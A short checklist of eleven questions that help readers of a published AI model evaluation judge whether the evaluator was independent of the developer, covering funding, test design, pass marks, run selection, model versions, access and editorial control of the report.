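A reader can use these questions to find out which roles were separate in a published evaluation. If the report doesn't answer one, it is safest to assume that the developer had some control over that part.

1. Who chose the evaluator, and could the developer have replaced it after an unfavourable result?
2. Who paid, and does the evaluator or its parent company do any other business with the developer?
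3. Who wrote the test items, who checked the answers, and had the developer seen any of the items before?
4. Who set the pass mark, and is there a dated copy from before the first scored run?
5. Who ran the tests, on whose computers and with whose harness?
6. Who chose which runs to count, and does the report account for all the others?
7. Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and is it the version that customers get?
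8. What access did the evaluator ask for and not receive?
9. Who could edit, delay or block the report, and does it mark where the developer removed something?
10. Has anyone outside the original team repeated part of the test or examined its records?
11. Who licensed the evaluator, if anyone, and does that body also evaluate models?
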